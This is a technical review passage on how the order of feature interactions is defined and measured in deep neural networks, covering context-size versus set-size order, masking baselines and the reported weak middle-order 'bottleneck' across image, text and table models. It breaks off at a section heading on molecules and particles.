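# The order of feature interactions in deep networks and in human cognition

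## What a feature interaction is and what its order means

A deep neural network is a computer program that passes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, through many layers of simple arithmetic to produce a score, for instance how likely the photograph is to show a bird. The input is made of parts, such as the patches of a photograph, the words of a sentence, or the columns in a row of a table. Sometimes each part raises or lowers the score by its own amount, whatever the other parts are, and the score is the sum of those amounts. Often, though, one part's effect on the score depends on which other parts are present. Researchers then say that the parts interact, and the order of the interaction is roughly the number of parts involved. People, too, may judge a face or a sentence by adding up its parts or by responding to combinations of them.

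In their survey *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021) define a feature interaction as any non-additive effect of several features on an outcome. For example, in the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₁x₂, x₁ and x₂ are features and the w's are fixed weights. The first two terms are the features' separate effects, and the third is their interaction, because the effect of x₁ on the score depends on the value of x₂. Similarly, in a film review, "good" on its own counts in the film's favour, but putting "not" in front of it reverses that. For images, the survey gives the example of a dog's ears, nose and eyes, which together support the answer "dog".

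Tsang and colleagues trace the idea of feature interactions to nineteenth-century farm trials at Rothamsted in England, where John Lawes and Joseph Gilbert varied several factors in the same experiment. The statistician Ronald Fisher later insisted on such designs, arguing that changing one factor at a time reveals nothing about interactions.

### Exclusive-or and parity

The standard small example is exclusive-or. Two features are each on (1) or off (0), and the label is 1 when exactly one is on. The last column of the table shows an additive score, which starts at c and adds a if the first feature is on and b if the second is on.

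| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Label | Additive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | c |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | c + a |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | c + b |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | c + a + b |

To get the labels right, the two middle scores would have to lie above some threshold and the top and bottom scores below it. But both pairs add up to 2c + a + b. Two numbers above a threshold can't have the same total as two numbers below it, so no choice of a, b and c works.

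Neither feature predicts the label on its own. If all four rows are equally common, half the cases with feature 1 on have label 1, and so do half the cases with it off. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, drew this as four clumps of points at the corners of a square, with opposite corners sharing a label. The two classes overlap completely along either side of the square but are easy to separate in the plane. Their point was that an analyst who discards every variable that is useless by itself may discard a pair that together predicts the label perfectly.

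Software can also mishandle this case. *Explaining the data or explaining a model?* (2020) reports an example with XGBoost, a widely used program that builds many small decision trees. Its importance scores attributed everything to one of the two exclusive-or features and nothing to the other, although both have the same role.

Exclusive-or is part of more ordinary rules, such as "and" (the label is 1 when both features are on) and "or" (the label is 1 when at least one is). "And" equals the sum of the two features minus exclusive-or, all divided by two. "Or" equals the sum plus exclusive-or, all divided by two. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) makes the general point that if an interaction is whatever the separate effects can't explain, then "and" and "or" both contain the same interaction, exclusive-or, and differ from it only by what each feature contributes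 on its own.

Parity extends exclusive-or to more features by making the label 1 when an odd number of them are on. With three features, knowing any two of them doesn't help you predict the label. If features 1 and 2 are both on, for example, the label is 1 if feature 3 is on and 0 if it is off. As Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) note in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, averaging the label over any one of the three inputs leaves a constant ½. *A study of local optima for learning feature interactions using neural networks* (2020) uses versions with three, four and five relevant features hidden among irrelevant ones, where a model that uses only some of the relevant features cannot tell the classes apart.

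Some problems need exactly two features at once, and others need exactly three, or five. For photographs and sentences, this number isn't known in advance, so researchers have to measure it.

### Masking parts of a face

Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, study a network that decides whether a person in a photograph wears eyeglasses. They cut each face into nine parts: forehead, left eye, right eye, nose, left cheek, right cheek, mouth, chin and hair. Each part is one input variable, a unit of the input that the experimenter can keep or remove. The number of input variables, n, is 9 here.

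A network needs a complete image as input, so researchers usually remove a part by masking it, which means overwriting it with a fixed baseline value meant to carry no information. In *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021) fill a masked image patch with the average pixel value over their images, and a masked table column with that column's average. For text, Zhang and colleagues replace the list of numbers that represents a word inside the network with a neutral one.

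For any set S of input variables, v(S) is the network's output score when we keep the variables in S and mask the rest. If S contains the two eyes and the nose, v(S) is the score for a face with only the eyes and nose showing. If S contains every variable, v(S) is the score for the untouched photograph, and if S is empty, it is the score for an image with the whole face masked. The score is usually the log-odds of the correct answer, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability the network gives that answer to the probability it gives all other answers.

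Nine parts form 512 different sets, and a computer can run the network on all of them, but with twenty parts there are more than a million. Experimenters therefore use patches instead of single pixels, and when there are many patches, they test a random sample of the sets.

The scores v(S) are enough to compute an interaction. Deng and colleagues give the example of a mouth and a nose. The mouth's importance is how much the score changes when the mouth is unmasked, and it can be measured with the nose masked or visible. If the mouth's importance is 0.1 higher when the nose is visible, the interaction between the two is 0.1. The interaction is negative when each part reduces the other's importance. More generally, an interaction is the part of several variables' joint effect that is not the sum of their smaller effects.

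The size of that number depends on the baseline, sometimes heavily. In the exclusive-or example with both features on, the label is 0. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, use a baseline with both features off. Restoring either feature alone raises the score from 0 to 1, but restoring both returns it to 0. The subtraction above then gives an interaction of −2, which cancels the two positive separate effects. If the baseline is instead the average, ½, the score is ½ whenever one or both features are masked. Restoring one feature alone then has no effect, but restoring both lowers the score to 0, so the interaction is −½ for the same function and input. Aghilar and colleagues, who fill the gaps with values drawn from other data, state that the choice of filling defines the quantity being estimated. Any claim that a network has strong interactions of a given order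 therefore depends on a baseline, even when the baseline isn't stated.

Researchers in this field often write that a network "encodes" an interaction, such as one between the mouth and the nose. This means only that the output responds to masking in the way just described, not that the network contains a mouth-and-nose detector. Zhang and colleagues state explicitly that their interactions belong to the network as a whole and not to particular neurons, and they contrast their work with research that looks for the functions of single neurons or circuits. They also grant that a list of interactions is only one possible description of what a network computes.

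### One word for two quantities

"Order" has two meanings in this field, and most of the confusion about the results starts here.

Zhang and colleagues define the order of an interaction as the number of variables in the interacting set. For example, an effect that appears only when the left eye, the right eye and the nose are all present has order three. We call this set-size order. Tsang and colleagues similarly use "higher-order" for interactions among more than two features.

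Deng and colleagues always measure the interaction between a pair of variables. The order of the interaction, here called context-size order, is the number of other variables left unmasked during the measurement. This measure comes from an earlier paper, *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View* (2020). The interaction between mouth and nose has order zero when everything else is masked, order two when two other parts are visible, and order seven when all seven other parts are visible. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the work, explains that low, middle and high orders in this sense describe the same pair with different numbers of other variables unmasked.

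Parity of three shows how much the two numbers can differ. When all three features are on, the label is 1, and masking with the average makes the score ½ whenever any feature is missing. By set size, there is a single interaction, of order three, because the score rises by ½ only when all three features are present. For context size, we measure features 1 and 2 as a pair. With feature 3 masked, restoring them does nothing, so the interaction of order zero is 0. With feature 3 present, restoring both raises the score by ½ while restoring either alone does nothing, so the three-way effect appears as a pair interaction of order one, with value ½.

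Researchers who want a single number for the pair must then decide how to handle those two readings. Aghilar and colleagues prove that, on this example, some established pair measures return zero because they attribute the effect to all three features jointly, and that others return a quarter (positive or negative, depending on the input), the average of 0 and ½. They consider both answers unsatisfactory.

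Context-size order can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose the label is the exclusive-or of features 1 and 2, and feature 3 is irrelevant. The set-size order is two. The pair interacts equally strongly whether feature 3 is visible or masked, so its context-size reading is the same at order zero and order one. In an image with hundreds of patches, a two-patch effect that no other patch alters would appear at full strength at every context size, including the largest. **A strong high-order reading by context size therefore shows that two parts interact while many others are in view, not that many parts are combining.**

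The papers don't always distinguish the two measures. In slides for their conference talk, Deng and colleagues describe simple concepts as "composed of a few patches" and complex ones as composed of a massive number, which measures complexity by set size. The same slides then define order by context, with a pair of patches among 2 others as the simple case and a pair among 17 others as the complex one. Adding to the confusion, both measures come largely from the same research group, around Quanshi Zhang at Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

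### The claim about networks and people

In a paper presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2022, Deng and colleagues concluded that networks and people rely on combinations of different sizes. They reported that networks encode strong interactions between two patches when very few or nearly all of the other patches are in view, but only weak ones when about half are. They called this weakness in the middle the representation bottleneck.

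Deng and colleagues then compared this finding with a description of human sight. A person shown a few scattered patches from a photograph of a horse can make little of them. A person shown nearly the whole photograph already knows that it is a horse, so a few more patches add almost nothing. On this account, people gain the most from a moderate number of patches, which is where networks respond least. Deng and colleagues called this mismatch a cognition gap, but they ran no experiment with human participants. The extended version of 2025 renames the finding the interaction bottleneck, and its main text makes no comparison with people.

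In this claim, order means context size, and the claim is that networks encode middle-order interactions weakly. Deng and colleagues reported strong interactions at both low and high orders, so "networks prefer simple interactions and people prefer complex ones" is not an accurate summary. If a network simply preferred low orders, its measured interaction strength would fall as the context grew. There is separate evidence that networks favour low orders, some of it from Zhang and colleagues, but there order means the number of features in the interacting set, and a result about one kind of order doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

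## How interaction order is measured in a network

Every measure of interaction order starts from the scores v(S), which researchers get by running a network on many masked copies of one input. The measures differ in how they add and subtract those scores, and they can assign different orders to the same function.

### Pairs in a context

Take two variables, i and j, and a set S of other variables that stay visible. S is the context. The interaction of the pair in that context is

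Δv(i,j,S) = v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

This is the mouth-and-nose subtraction written as a formula, with the variables in S visible throughout.

A negative value often means that two parts are redundant. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) examined a model that correctly described a photograph of a dog playing with a basketball. The dog and the ball interacted positively, because together they added more support for the description than the sum of what each added alone. Different parts of the dog interacted negatively, because each added less when the others were visible.

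To get one number for each context size, Deng and colleagues average over contexts:

I^(m)(i,j) = the average of Δv(i,j,S) over all sets S of exactly m other variables

The value of m runs from 0 to n − 2. To describe a whole network, they take the absolute value of I^(m)(i,j), average it over pairs and inputs, and divide by the mean of those averages across all values of m. The result, J^(m), equals 1 when interactions at context size m have average strength. The weak middle they reported is a dip in the curve of J^(m) against m.

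J^(m) takes the absolute value after averaging over contexts, so interactions of opposite sign can cancel. With ten variables, a pair has 70 contexts of size 4 but only one of size 0 and one of size 8. If the pair's interaction is +1 in half of the 70 contexts and −1 in the other half, I^(4) is zero even though the pair interacts in every context. A low J^(m) in the middle may therefore mean that pairs interact weakly when half the image is visible, or that they interact strongly but in opposite directions depending on which half is visible.

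Deng and colleagues also prove that the score for the complete input equals v of the empty set, plus each variable's separate effect, plus every I^(m)(i,j) times a weight of (n − 1 − m)/(n(n − 1)), with each pair counted twice. The weight shrinks as the context grows. With 100 variables, an interaction measured in the largest context contributes 1/99 as much as an equally strong one measured with all other variables masked. J^(m) leaves out these weights, so the curve can be high at its right-hand end even if large-context interactions make up little of the score.

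### Sets of variables

The standard measure of set-size order is the Harsanyi dividend, named after the game theorist John Harsanyi. For a set S, it is an alternating sum over all the subsets T of S, where |S| is the number of variables in S:

U(S) = the sum of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) × v(T)

For one variable, this is v(a) − v(∅), where ∅ is the empty set. For two, it is v(ab) − v(a) − v(b) + v(∅), which equals the pair's interaction at m = 0. For three, it is v(abc) − v(ab) − v(ac) − v(bc) + v(a) + v(b) + v(c) − v(∅), or the joint effect minus the effects of every smaller subset.

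Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) explain in *Towards the Difficulty for a Deep Neural Network to Learn Concepts* that, for each of the 2^n masked inputs, the score v(T) equals the sum of the dividends of all subsets of T. We can therefore read each dividend as an "and" rule that adds U(S) to the score only when all the variables in S are visible.

An "or" rule can take many dividends to describe. Suppose a score is 1 when at least one of ten words is visible and 0 otherwise. It has 1,023 nonzero dividends, +1 for every set with an odd number of words and −1 for every non-empty set with an even number. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe a network with AND-OR interactions. An AND effect counts when all the variables in its set are visible, and an OR effect counts when at least one is. The ten-word rule then needs only one OR effect, of order ten.

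*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) calculates interaction effects by dividing the network's score into an AND part and an OR part. The AND effects are the dividends of the AND part. To get the OR effects, it swaps the visible and masked variables in the OR part, applies the same alternating sum, and reverses the sign.

There are many ways to divide the score, so researchers need a rule to choose one. Zhang and colleagues choose the effects with the smallest total absolute value that still match the network's score on every masked input to within a set tolerance. The tolerance is 2% of the average difference between the score for a complete input and the score for a fully masked one. Minimising the total pushes most effects towards zero. With ten variables there are 2,048 possible effects, and the 100 largest reproduced the networks' scores with an R² of about 0.997, where 1 is a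 perfect match. This is good evidence that a short description exists, but the orders in it depend partly on the preference for short descriptions, because other AND-OR models would match the scores equally well.

### From set size to context size

A formula links the two kinds of order. To derive it, replace each of the four scores in Δv(i,j,S) by the sum of its dividends. A dividend whose set contains neither i nor j occurs in all four scores, twice with a plus and twice with a minus, and cancels. A dividend whose set contains i but not j occurs in v(S with i and j) and in v(S with i), and cancels too. The same goes for j without i. The only dividends left belong to sets that contain both i and j, together with some subset T of the context:

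Δv(i,j,S) = the sum of U(T with i and j) over all subsets T of S

Now average over the contexts of size m. Each dividend counts only in the contexts that contain all of its T. The share of contexts that do is C(m,|T|)/C(n−2,|T|), where C(p,q) is the number of ways to choose q things from p. So

I^(m)(i,j) = the sum, over all sets T of other variables, of C(m,|T|)/C(n−2,|T|) × U(T with i and j)

The share is zero when T has more than m members, so an interaction of context-size order m mixes effects with set-size orders from 2 to m + 2. Deng and colleagues prove a relation of this kind for the total over all m, in which each dividend has the weight (n − 1)/(|T| + 1). Summing the formula over m gives the same weights.

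When n is large, the share is close to (m/n)^|T|. With half of the other variables visible, a three-variable effect counts at half strength and a ten-variable effect at about 1/256. With 90% visible, the ten-variable effect counts at about 43%. Effects that involve many variables therefore contribute little until the context is nearly complete.

The shares never fall as m grows, so if all the dividends containing a certain pair have the same sign, the size of I^(m) for that pair never falls either. A dip at intermediate values of m requires positive and negative dividends that partly cancel.

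For example, take four variables, a, b, c and d, and a score whose only non-zero dividends are 1 for a, 2 for ab, −3 for abc and 4 for abcd. The score is 1 when only a is visible, 3 with a and b, 0 with a, b and c, and 4 with all four. The table gives the interaction of a and b.

| Other variables visible (m) | Δv in each context | I^(m)(a,b) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 with c visible, 2 with d visible | 0.5 |
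| 2 | 3 with c and d visible | 3 |

The formula gives the same numbers. At m = 1, the three-variable effect has half weight, so the interaction is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. At m = 2, every effect has full weight, so the interaction is 2 − 3 + 4 = 3.

Measured by context size, this pair's interaction is weak at middle sizes. Measured by set size, its effects grow steadily in magnitude, from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4. The dip occurs because the effects of 2 and −3 offset each other, not because three-variable effects are lacking.

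A dip for one pair may not appear in J^(m), because J^(m) covers all the pairs. For this function, J^(m) over the six pairs rises from 0.27 at m = 0 to 0.47 at m = 1 and 2.27 at m = 2, mainly because the four-variable effect appears in every pair at m = 2.

For a single pair, the calculation can also be reversed. The differences between the successive values 2, 0.5 and 3 are −1.5 and 2.5, and the difference between those is 4. The first numbers at each step, 2, −1.5 and 4, are the average dividends of the two-, three- and four-variable sets that contain a and b (the −1.5 is the average of −3 for abc and 0 for abd). Reversing the calculation requires the signs, which J^(m) discards, so a published J^(m) curve can't be converted into a curve by set size.

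Two older quantities from game theory average over context sizes, so they have no order in the context-size sense. The Shapley value, a widely used importance score for one variable, is the average change in the score when that variable is unmasked, with every context size counting equally. This is equivalent to dividing each dividend equally among its members. In the example, c gets −1 from abc and +1 from abcd, so its Shapley value is zero even though it takes part in both effects. The Shapley interaction index, a similar quantity for pairs, is the plain average of I^(m)(i,j) over all m, which is 1.83 for a and b. Deng and colleagues introduce I^(m) in their 2025 paper to split this index by context size.

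### Products of features

Researchers also write scores as a product expansion, which is a weighted sum of products of variables that each equal +1 or −1. The order of a term is the number of variables multiplied together. The workshop notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) prove that every function of such variables has exactly one product expansion, also called its Fourier or Walsh expansion.

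If +1 stands for masked and −1 for visible, the "and" of two variables is

¼ − ¼x₁ − ¼x₂ + ¼x₁x₂

as *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) works out. "And" has a single dividend, of order two, but its product expansion has first-order terms as large as its second-order term. The table compares three simple functions, with "off" as the baseline and an AND-OR model that has to match exactly. It leaves out the constant terms.

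| Function of two variables | Harsanyi dividends | AND-OR interactions | Product expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| And | order 2: 1 | order 2: 1 (AND) | order 1: −¼, −¼; order 2: ¼ |
| Or | order 1: 1, 1; order 2: −1 | order 2: 1 (OR) | order 1: −¼, −¼; order 2: −¼ |
| Exclusive-or | order 1: 1, 1; order 2: −2 | order 2: 1 (OR), −1 (AND) | order 2: −½ |

The gap between the two descriptions widens with more variables. The "and" of ten variables is a single dividend of order ten, but its product expansion has 1,024 terms of equal size, of which 252 have order five and one has order ten. The same network could therefore be said to rely on fifth-order interactions in one description but not in the other.

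The weight of x_i x_j in the product expansion is one quarter of the average of Δv(i,j,S) over all contexts S, weighted equally. Nearly all subsets of a large set contain about half of its members, so this average depends almost entirely on I^(m) with m near n/2. For an image with many patches, weak interactions at middle context sizes therefore correspond to small second-order terms in the expansion.

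Kang and colleagues convert products to dividends by adding up the weights of all the products that include every variable in S and multiplying the sum by (−2)^|S|. For ten variables the multiplier is 1,024, so an error of 0.001 in one weight becomes an error of about 1 in the dividend. *Learning to Understand* (2024) searched for large dividends directly, and Kang and colleagues blame this amplification for that method's failure in practice. They prefer to estimate the product expansion first, keep its few large terms, and calculate dividends from those. Because the multiplier grows with order, a high-order dividend calculated directly from scores deserves more suspicion than a low-order one.

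### The number of masked inputs

Computing every dividend exactly requires all 2^n runs of the network and then, as *Learning to Understand* notes, about n × 2^n arithmetic steps. Kang and colleagues put the practical limit of exhaustive methods at about 20 variables.

Their own method, SPEX, handles about 1,000. It chooses which variables to mask using an error-correcting code, a technique engineers developed for recovering messages from noisy transmissions. If only a few product terms are large, the pattern of scores is enough to identify them. By their formula, 1,000 variables need roughly 40,000 runs. *ProxySPEX* (2025) reduces the number further by relying on an observed regularity in language models, that large high-order terms usually come with large terms for their subsets. (Some of this regularity is arithmetic, since the expansion of any "and" contains a term for every subset.)

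These shortcuts assume much of what a study of interaction order is meant to find out. SPEX's settings limit the search to products of at most about five variables, and Kang and colleagues warn that the method can fail when there is no short list of large terms. SPEX is useful for explaining a particular answer from a language model, but it can't show that high-order interactions are absent.

Deng and colleagues sampled instead. For image networks, they used 50 correctly classified images, 200 pairs of patches per image, 13 context sizes, and 100 random contexts for each pair and size. Each Δv takes four scores, so this requires as many as 52 million scores per network. To check the sampling, they repeated it on two networks. Estimates of J^(m) for an image differed by less than 5% on average when they redrew the contexts, and by less than 10% when they redrew the pairs.

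The curves are stable, but they give little information about interactions between distant parts of an image. The paired patches were never more than two patches apart, because neighbours tend to interact more strongly. An average over 100 contexts also contains some random error, which the absolute value turns into a positive contribution. The true values may therefore be lower than the measured ones at middle context sizes, where 100 contexts are a tiny fraction of the total.

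### The choice of variables

Order is a count of variables, so it depends on what the experimenter treats as a variable. In the four-variable example, treating c and d as a single patch that is either visible or masked leaves three variables. The interaction of a and b is then 2 when the merged patch is masked and 3 when it is visible. The function is unchanged, but the weak middle-order interaction disappears and the four-variable effect becomes part of a three-variable one.

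Liu and colleagues note that a person recognises a large ball as easily as a small one. But a network needs a higher-order interaction to check that the large ball has one colour throughout, because the interaction must include every pixel the ball covers. They conclude that the order of an interaction shouldn't be treated as a measure of how difficult it is for a person.

The measured interactions also depend on which variables stay visible throughout. For image networks, Zhang and colleagues divide an early layer's output into a grid of 25 blocks and use only the ten most active as variables. The other fifteen are never masked, so an effect that needs three of the ten blocks and two of the fifteen would count as order three. In the four-variable example, keeping d permanently visible adds the four-variable effect of 4 to the three-variable effect, changing it from −3 to +1. Zhang and colleagues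 make the same kind of choice for text, where they pick about ten words or phrases by hand.

### What masking does to the network

All these measures assume that masking a part removes its information and does nothing else. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) showed in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that this assumption is badly wrong for a common type of image network. They blacked out 16-by-16-pixel patches of photographs and gave the results to ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image. It increasingly answered "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which describe the pattern of black squares better than the photograph. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of its wrong answers had little to do with the original content. Filling the patches with something other than black led to similar conclusions.

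They also tested LIME, a popular method that scores image regions by switching them on and off, using eight different colours to fill the switched-off regions. For ResNet-50, LIME's top-ranked regions overlapped between colours hardly more than randomly chosen regions would.

Neither experiment measured interactions, but the results have serious implications for I^(m). A context of 10% of the patches means masking about 90% of the image, so the low-order end of the curve comes from the images on which a convolutional network's output depends least on the photograph. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) likewise reports that the distortion correlates strongly with the fraction of features masked. In one example, masking irrelevant areas of a brain scan caused a network that had correctly found a tumour to change its answer to "healthy",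 even though the tumour was still visible.

Some of the distortion from masking cancels when an interaction is computed. Suppose masking adds an amount g(k) to the score that depends only on the number k of visible variables. Δv then changes by g(m+2) − 2g(m+1) + g(m). This is zero if every masked patch shifts the score by the same amount. If the shift per patch grows or shrinks as more patches are masked, it adds the same spurious interaction to every pair at that order. The subtraction doesn't remove the effect of edges between masked and unmasked patches. Two masks can also join into one shape when the patches are neighbours, as in the pairs Deng and colleagues used.

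One remedy, which Jain and colleagues recommend, is to use vision transformers. These treat an image as a set of separate patches, so an experimenter can leave patches out instead of painting over them. With patches left out, the transformer's prediction mostly stayed the same or changed to a related one. Convolutional networks don't allow this because they need a complete rectangle of pixels. Retraining them on images with half the patches missing reduced the problem, but the measurements then describe the retrained network, not the original.

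Sridhar and colleagues propose a method that takes less computation than retraining the network. They fit a simple linear correction to the network's outputs, preferably a separate one for each fraction of the input masked, so that the outputs on masked inputs match those on complete ones. In their medical tests, this was competitive with retraining and sometimes better, and they conclude that the bias is often superficial. However, they tested importance scores for single features, so how the correction affects interactions of different orders is an open question. The correction might also remove some of the real effect of losing information, because it pulls the output for a masked input towards the output for the complete one.

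### The choice of baseline

In *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) criticise the usual baselines. Replacing pixels in a photograph with their average value produces grey squares, and replacing them with zeros produces black ones. Either can create new edges. Blurring leaves the coarse shapes in place. They also prove that a wrong baseline can split one interaction into many, most of them of lower order.

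Their example is the function w(x_p − 2)(x_q − 3), evaluated at x_p = 3 and x_q = 4. If the baselines are 2 and 3, masking either variable makes the function zero, and the only nonzero dividend is w, for the pair. If both baselines are 1, the dividends are 2w for the empty set, −4w for p, −3w for q and 6w for the pair. With k wrong baselines, one interaction can turn into as many as 2^k. A list dominated by low-order interactions may therefore partly reflect the baseline, which is a reason for caution about measuring order by set size.

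The same paper compares baselines by the ratio of interaction effects that masking leaves behind or newly creates, where lower is better.

| Baseline | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Average value | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blurring | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Values predicted from the visible parts | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned baseline | 0.22 | 0.12 |

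The average value did well on digits but worst of all on photographs. Deng and colleagues used this baseline for their curves, including those on CIFAR-10. Ren and colleagues propose instead learning the baseline values that remove the most existing effects without adding new ones. The learned values do clearly best in the table, but the table measures almost exactly what they were optimized for. Ren and colleagues also define the best baseline as the one that gives the simplest set of interactions, so a short list obtained with learned baselines is weak evidence that the network itself is simple.

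Masking methods vary even among papers from this one research group. Liu and colleagues move a variable a fixed distance towards its average instead of replacing it with the average, because they consider this enough to remove the variable's information. Zhang and colleagues mask blocks inside an early layer of the network rather than patches of the image. Two curves of interaction strength by order can therefore differ because the networks differ or because the experimenters used different masking methods.

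## Measurements by context size: weak middle orders

The best-known curves of interaction strength against context size come from a paper that Deng and colleagues presented as a talk at ICLR 2022. They measured J^(m), the relative strength of pair interactions at context size m, in AlexNet, VGG-16 and four sizes of ResNet, all convolutional image networks. They used photographs from CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Tiny-ImageNet, three standard labelled collections.

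J^(m) was usually high when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the patches were visible, and low when about half were. The sampling was as described above, and each of the 50 ImageNet images came from a different one of the dataset's thousand classes.

J^(m) gives more weight to images on which the network's score varies more. To check that a few images with large variation weren't responsible for the result, Deng and colleagues also normalised each image separately before averaging, and the middle orders were still weak.

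Deng and colleagues also found weak middle orders on two tables, using plain networks of five and eight layers. One table has 12 columns of census data, and the other has 10 columns describing television footage, which the network uses to recognise commercials. They used 100 rows and every pair of columns. High-order interactions were stronger relative to other orders than they were on images. They suggest that recognising an image may depend mainly on low orders, and classifying a table row mainly on high ones.

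That comparison is loose because "high order" means something different in the two cases. The census table has twelve columns, so a pair can have at most ten others visible. That is 83% of the total, so no context reaches the 90% mark. The right-hand end of the curve is the single context containing all ten. On an ImageNet photograph, a high-order context contains well over a hundred patches.

### More kinds of network

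In the extended version of December 2025, Deng and colleagues also measured transformers, which let every part of the input directly influence every other part, and networks that classify three-dimensional shapes from points on their surfaces. The table lists everything they measured.

| Input | Networks | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | AlexNet, VGG-16, four ResNets, GoogLeNet | CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet, ImageNet |
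| Photographs | Vision transformers: ViT, DeiT, PVT, TNT, Swin | Tiny-ImageNet, ImageNet |
| 3D shapes | DGCNN, GCNN, PointConv, PointNet, PointNet++ | ModelNet10, ShapeNet |
| Text | BERT, DistilBERT, XLNet, ALBERT | SST-2, AG News, CoLA |
| Table rows | Plain networks with 5 and 8 layers | Census, television commercials |

They report a U-shaped curve in all these settings and call the weak middle universal. The vision transformers are the most useful addition, because convolutional networks build up their answer from small neighbourhoods, and a weak middle found only in them could have been caused by that design.

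The evidence on language is thin. All four language models date from 2018 or 2019, and they sorted short texts into a few classes: film reviews as positive or negative (SST-2), news items by topic (AG News), and sentences as grammatical or not (CoLA). The measurements include no current large language models, which read far longer texts and choose each next word from a large vocabulary, and they don't show what the curves for such models would look like. They also leave out image generators, speech recognisers and models that combine text with images.

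### Pairs, images and masking

Deng and colleagues interpret high-order interactions as global because they are measured with nearly the whole image in view. But the researchers paired only nearby patches, so the curves mostly show how interactions within a small area change as more of the surrounding image becomes visible.

The measurements used only images that the network classified correctly. This makes sense for explaining successful recognition, but a network's mistakes may involve a different mix of orders. Mistakes are also the first place to look for the effects of a missing kind of interaction.

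The 2025 paper also defines masking as replacement by a baseline value, typically the average, so the doubts raised above about the low-order end of the curve still apply. Repeating the vision-transformer measurements with patches removed instead of filled with grey would show how much of the rise at low orders depends on the filling.

### When the curve appears

Deng and colleagues (2025) also tracked the curve during training. The U shape was present by epoch 10 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and remained until the end. They conclude that the weak middle is an intrinsic property of how networks learn.

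In *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) had already measured the strength of ResNet's interactions from epoch 0, when its weights are still random. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, middle-order interactions were weaker than low- and high-order ones before any training, and training changed this pattern only a little.

**This is a serious problem for the idea that networks have difficulty learning middle orders.** A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if its curve already has the same shape, learning can't have produced that shape, although training might still fail to remove it. The weak middle could instead come from the network's design, the masking, or the averaging over contexts.

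Wu and colleagues argue that ResNet's design ties it to low orders because each of its filters covers a small area. Their own data make this hard to accept as the whole explanation. They also measured MLP-Mixer, an image network that connects all patches with one another, and its curve was similar to ResNet's before training. After training it was smoother than ResNet's, so design seems to have some influence. But small filters don't explain why the untrained curve also rises at the high end.

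### Other image networks

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *MogaNet*, measured several more networks on ImageNet, dividing each photograph into 196 patches. They also found weak middle orders, including in the vision transformer DeiT. SLaK, a convolutional network with filters 51 positions wide, showed the same pattern, so wide filters evidently don't remove it.

This supports the original finding, but it isn't independent of the confirmation by Wu and colleagues, because Siyuan Li and Stan Z. Li of Westlake University co-wrote both papers.

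Li and colleagues then designed a network, MogaNet, to encode more middle-order interactions. It runs filters of different reach in parallel and uses learned gates to control how much of their output passes on. Its measured curve showed stronger middle orders than those of the other networks. So the depth of the dip varies among image networks, and a designer can change it without changing the training objective.

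It is less clear how the design produces this effect. Li and colleagues say that the short-range filters capture low-order interactions and the long-range filters capture high-order ones. But the order m is the number of other patches left visible, not the distance a filter spans. A long-range filter could combine two distant patches while all the others are masked, which would be an interaction of order zero.

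They also suggest that the extra middle-order interactions are probably why MogaNet needs relatively few parameters for its accuracy. In one set of tests, adding the new parts step by step raised a small network's ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 79.0%. Those parts change the filters, the gates and the way the network mixes its channels, so the gain could have causes other than the extra middle-order interactions.

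### Radar images

The clearest exception is in *Analytical Interpretation of the Gap of CNN's Cognition*, where Feng, Ji and colleagues compared photographs with synthetic aperture radar images, which are pictures of the ground built from radar echoes. They used AlexNet, VGG-16 and two ResNets. The photographs came from ten ImageNet classes, and the radar images showed ten classes of ground vehicle.

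Their sampling was similar to that of Deng and colleagues but coarser. They took five images from each class, cut each into 81 patches, paired only adjacent patches, and drew 50 contexts for each pair and order. On photographs, all four networks had weak middle orders. On radar images, interactions were strongest at the middle orders. At high orders, AlexNet still had some interaction, while the other three had almost none.

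Feng and colleagues think the background is responsible. In a photograph, a few patches of waves may suggest a whale. A vehicle in a radar image usually stands on plain ground, so the visible patches reveal little until they cover enough of the vehicle. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. They could have done so by, for example, putting the vehicles on informative backgrounds or removing the backgrounds from the photographs.

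The formula for J^(m) printed in Feng and colleagues' paper lacks the absolute value. If they calculated it that way, positive and negative interactions of different pairs cancel, and their curves aren't directly comparable with those of Deng and colleagues. Their largest context is 90% of the patches, so the curves stop where the high end begins. One sentence in the conclusion also states the opposite of the finding in the abstract and results section.

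Still, they treated both kinds of image the same way, so the contrast between the two curves is more trustworthy than the exact shape of either. If the contrast holds up, it also limits the other explanations. The same network designs and averaging gave opposite curves, so the shape must depend partly on the images.

### Molecules and particles

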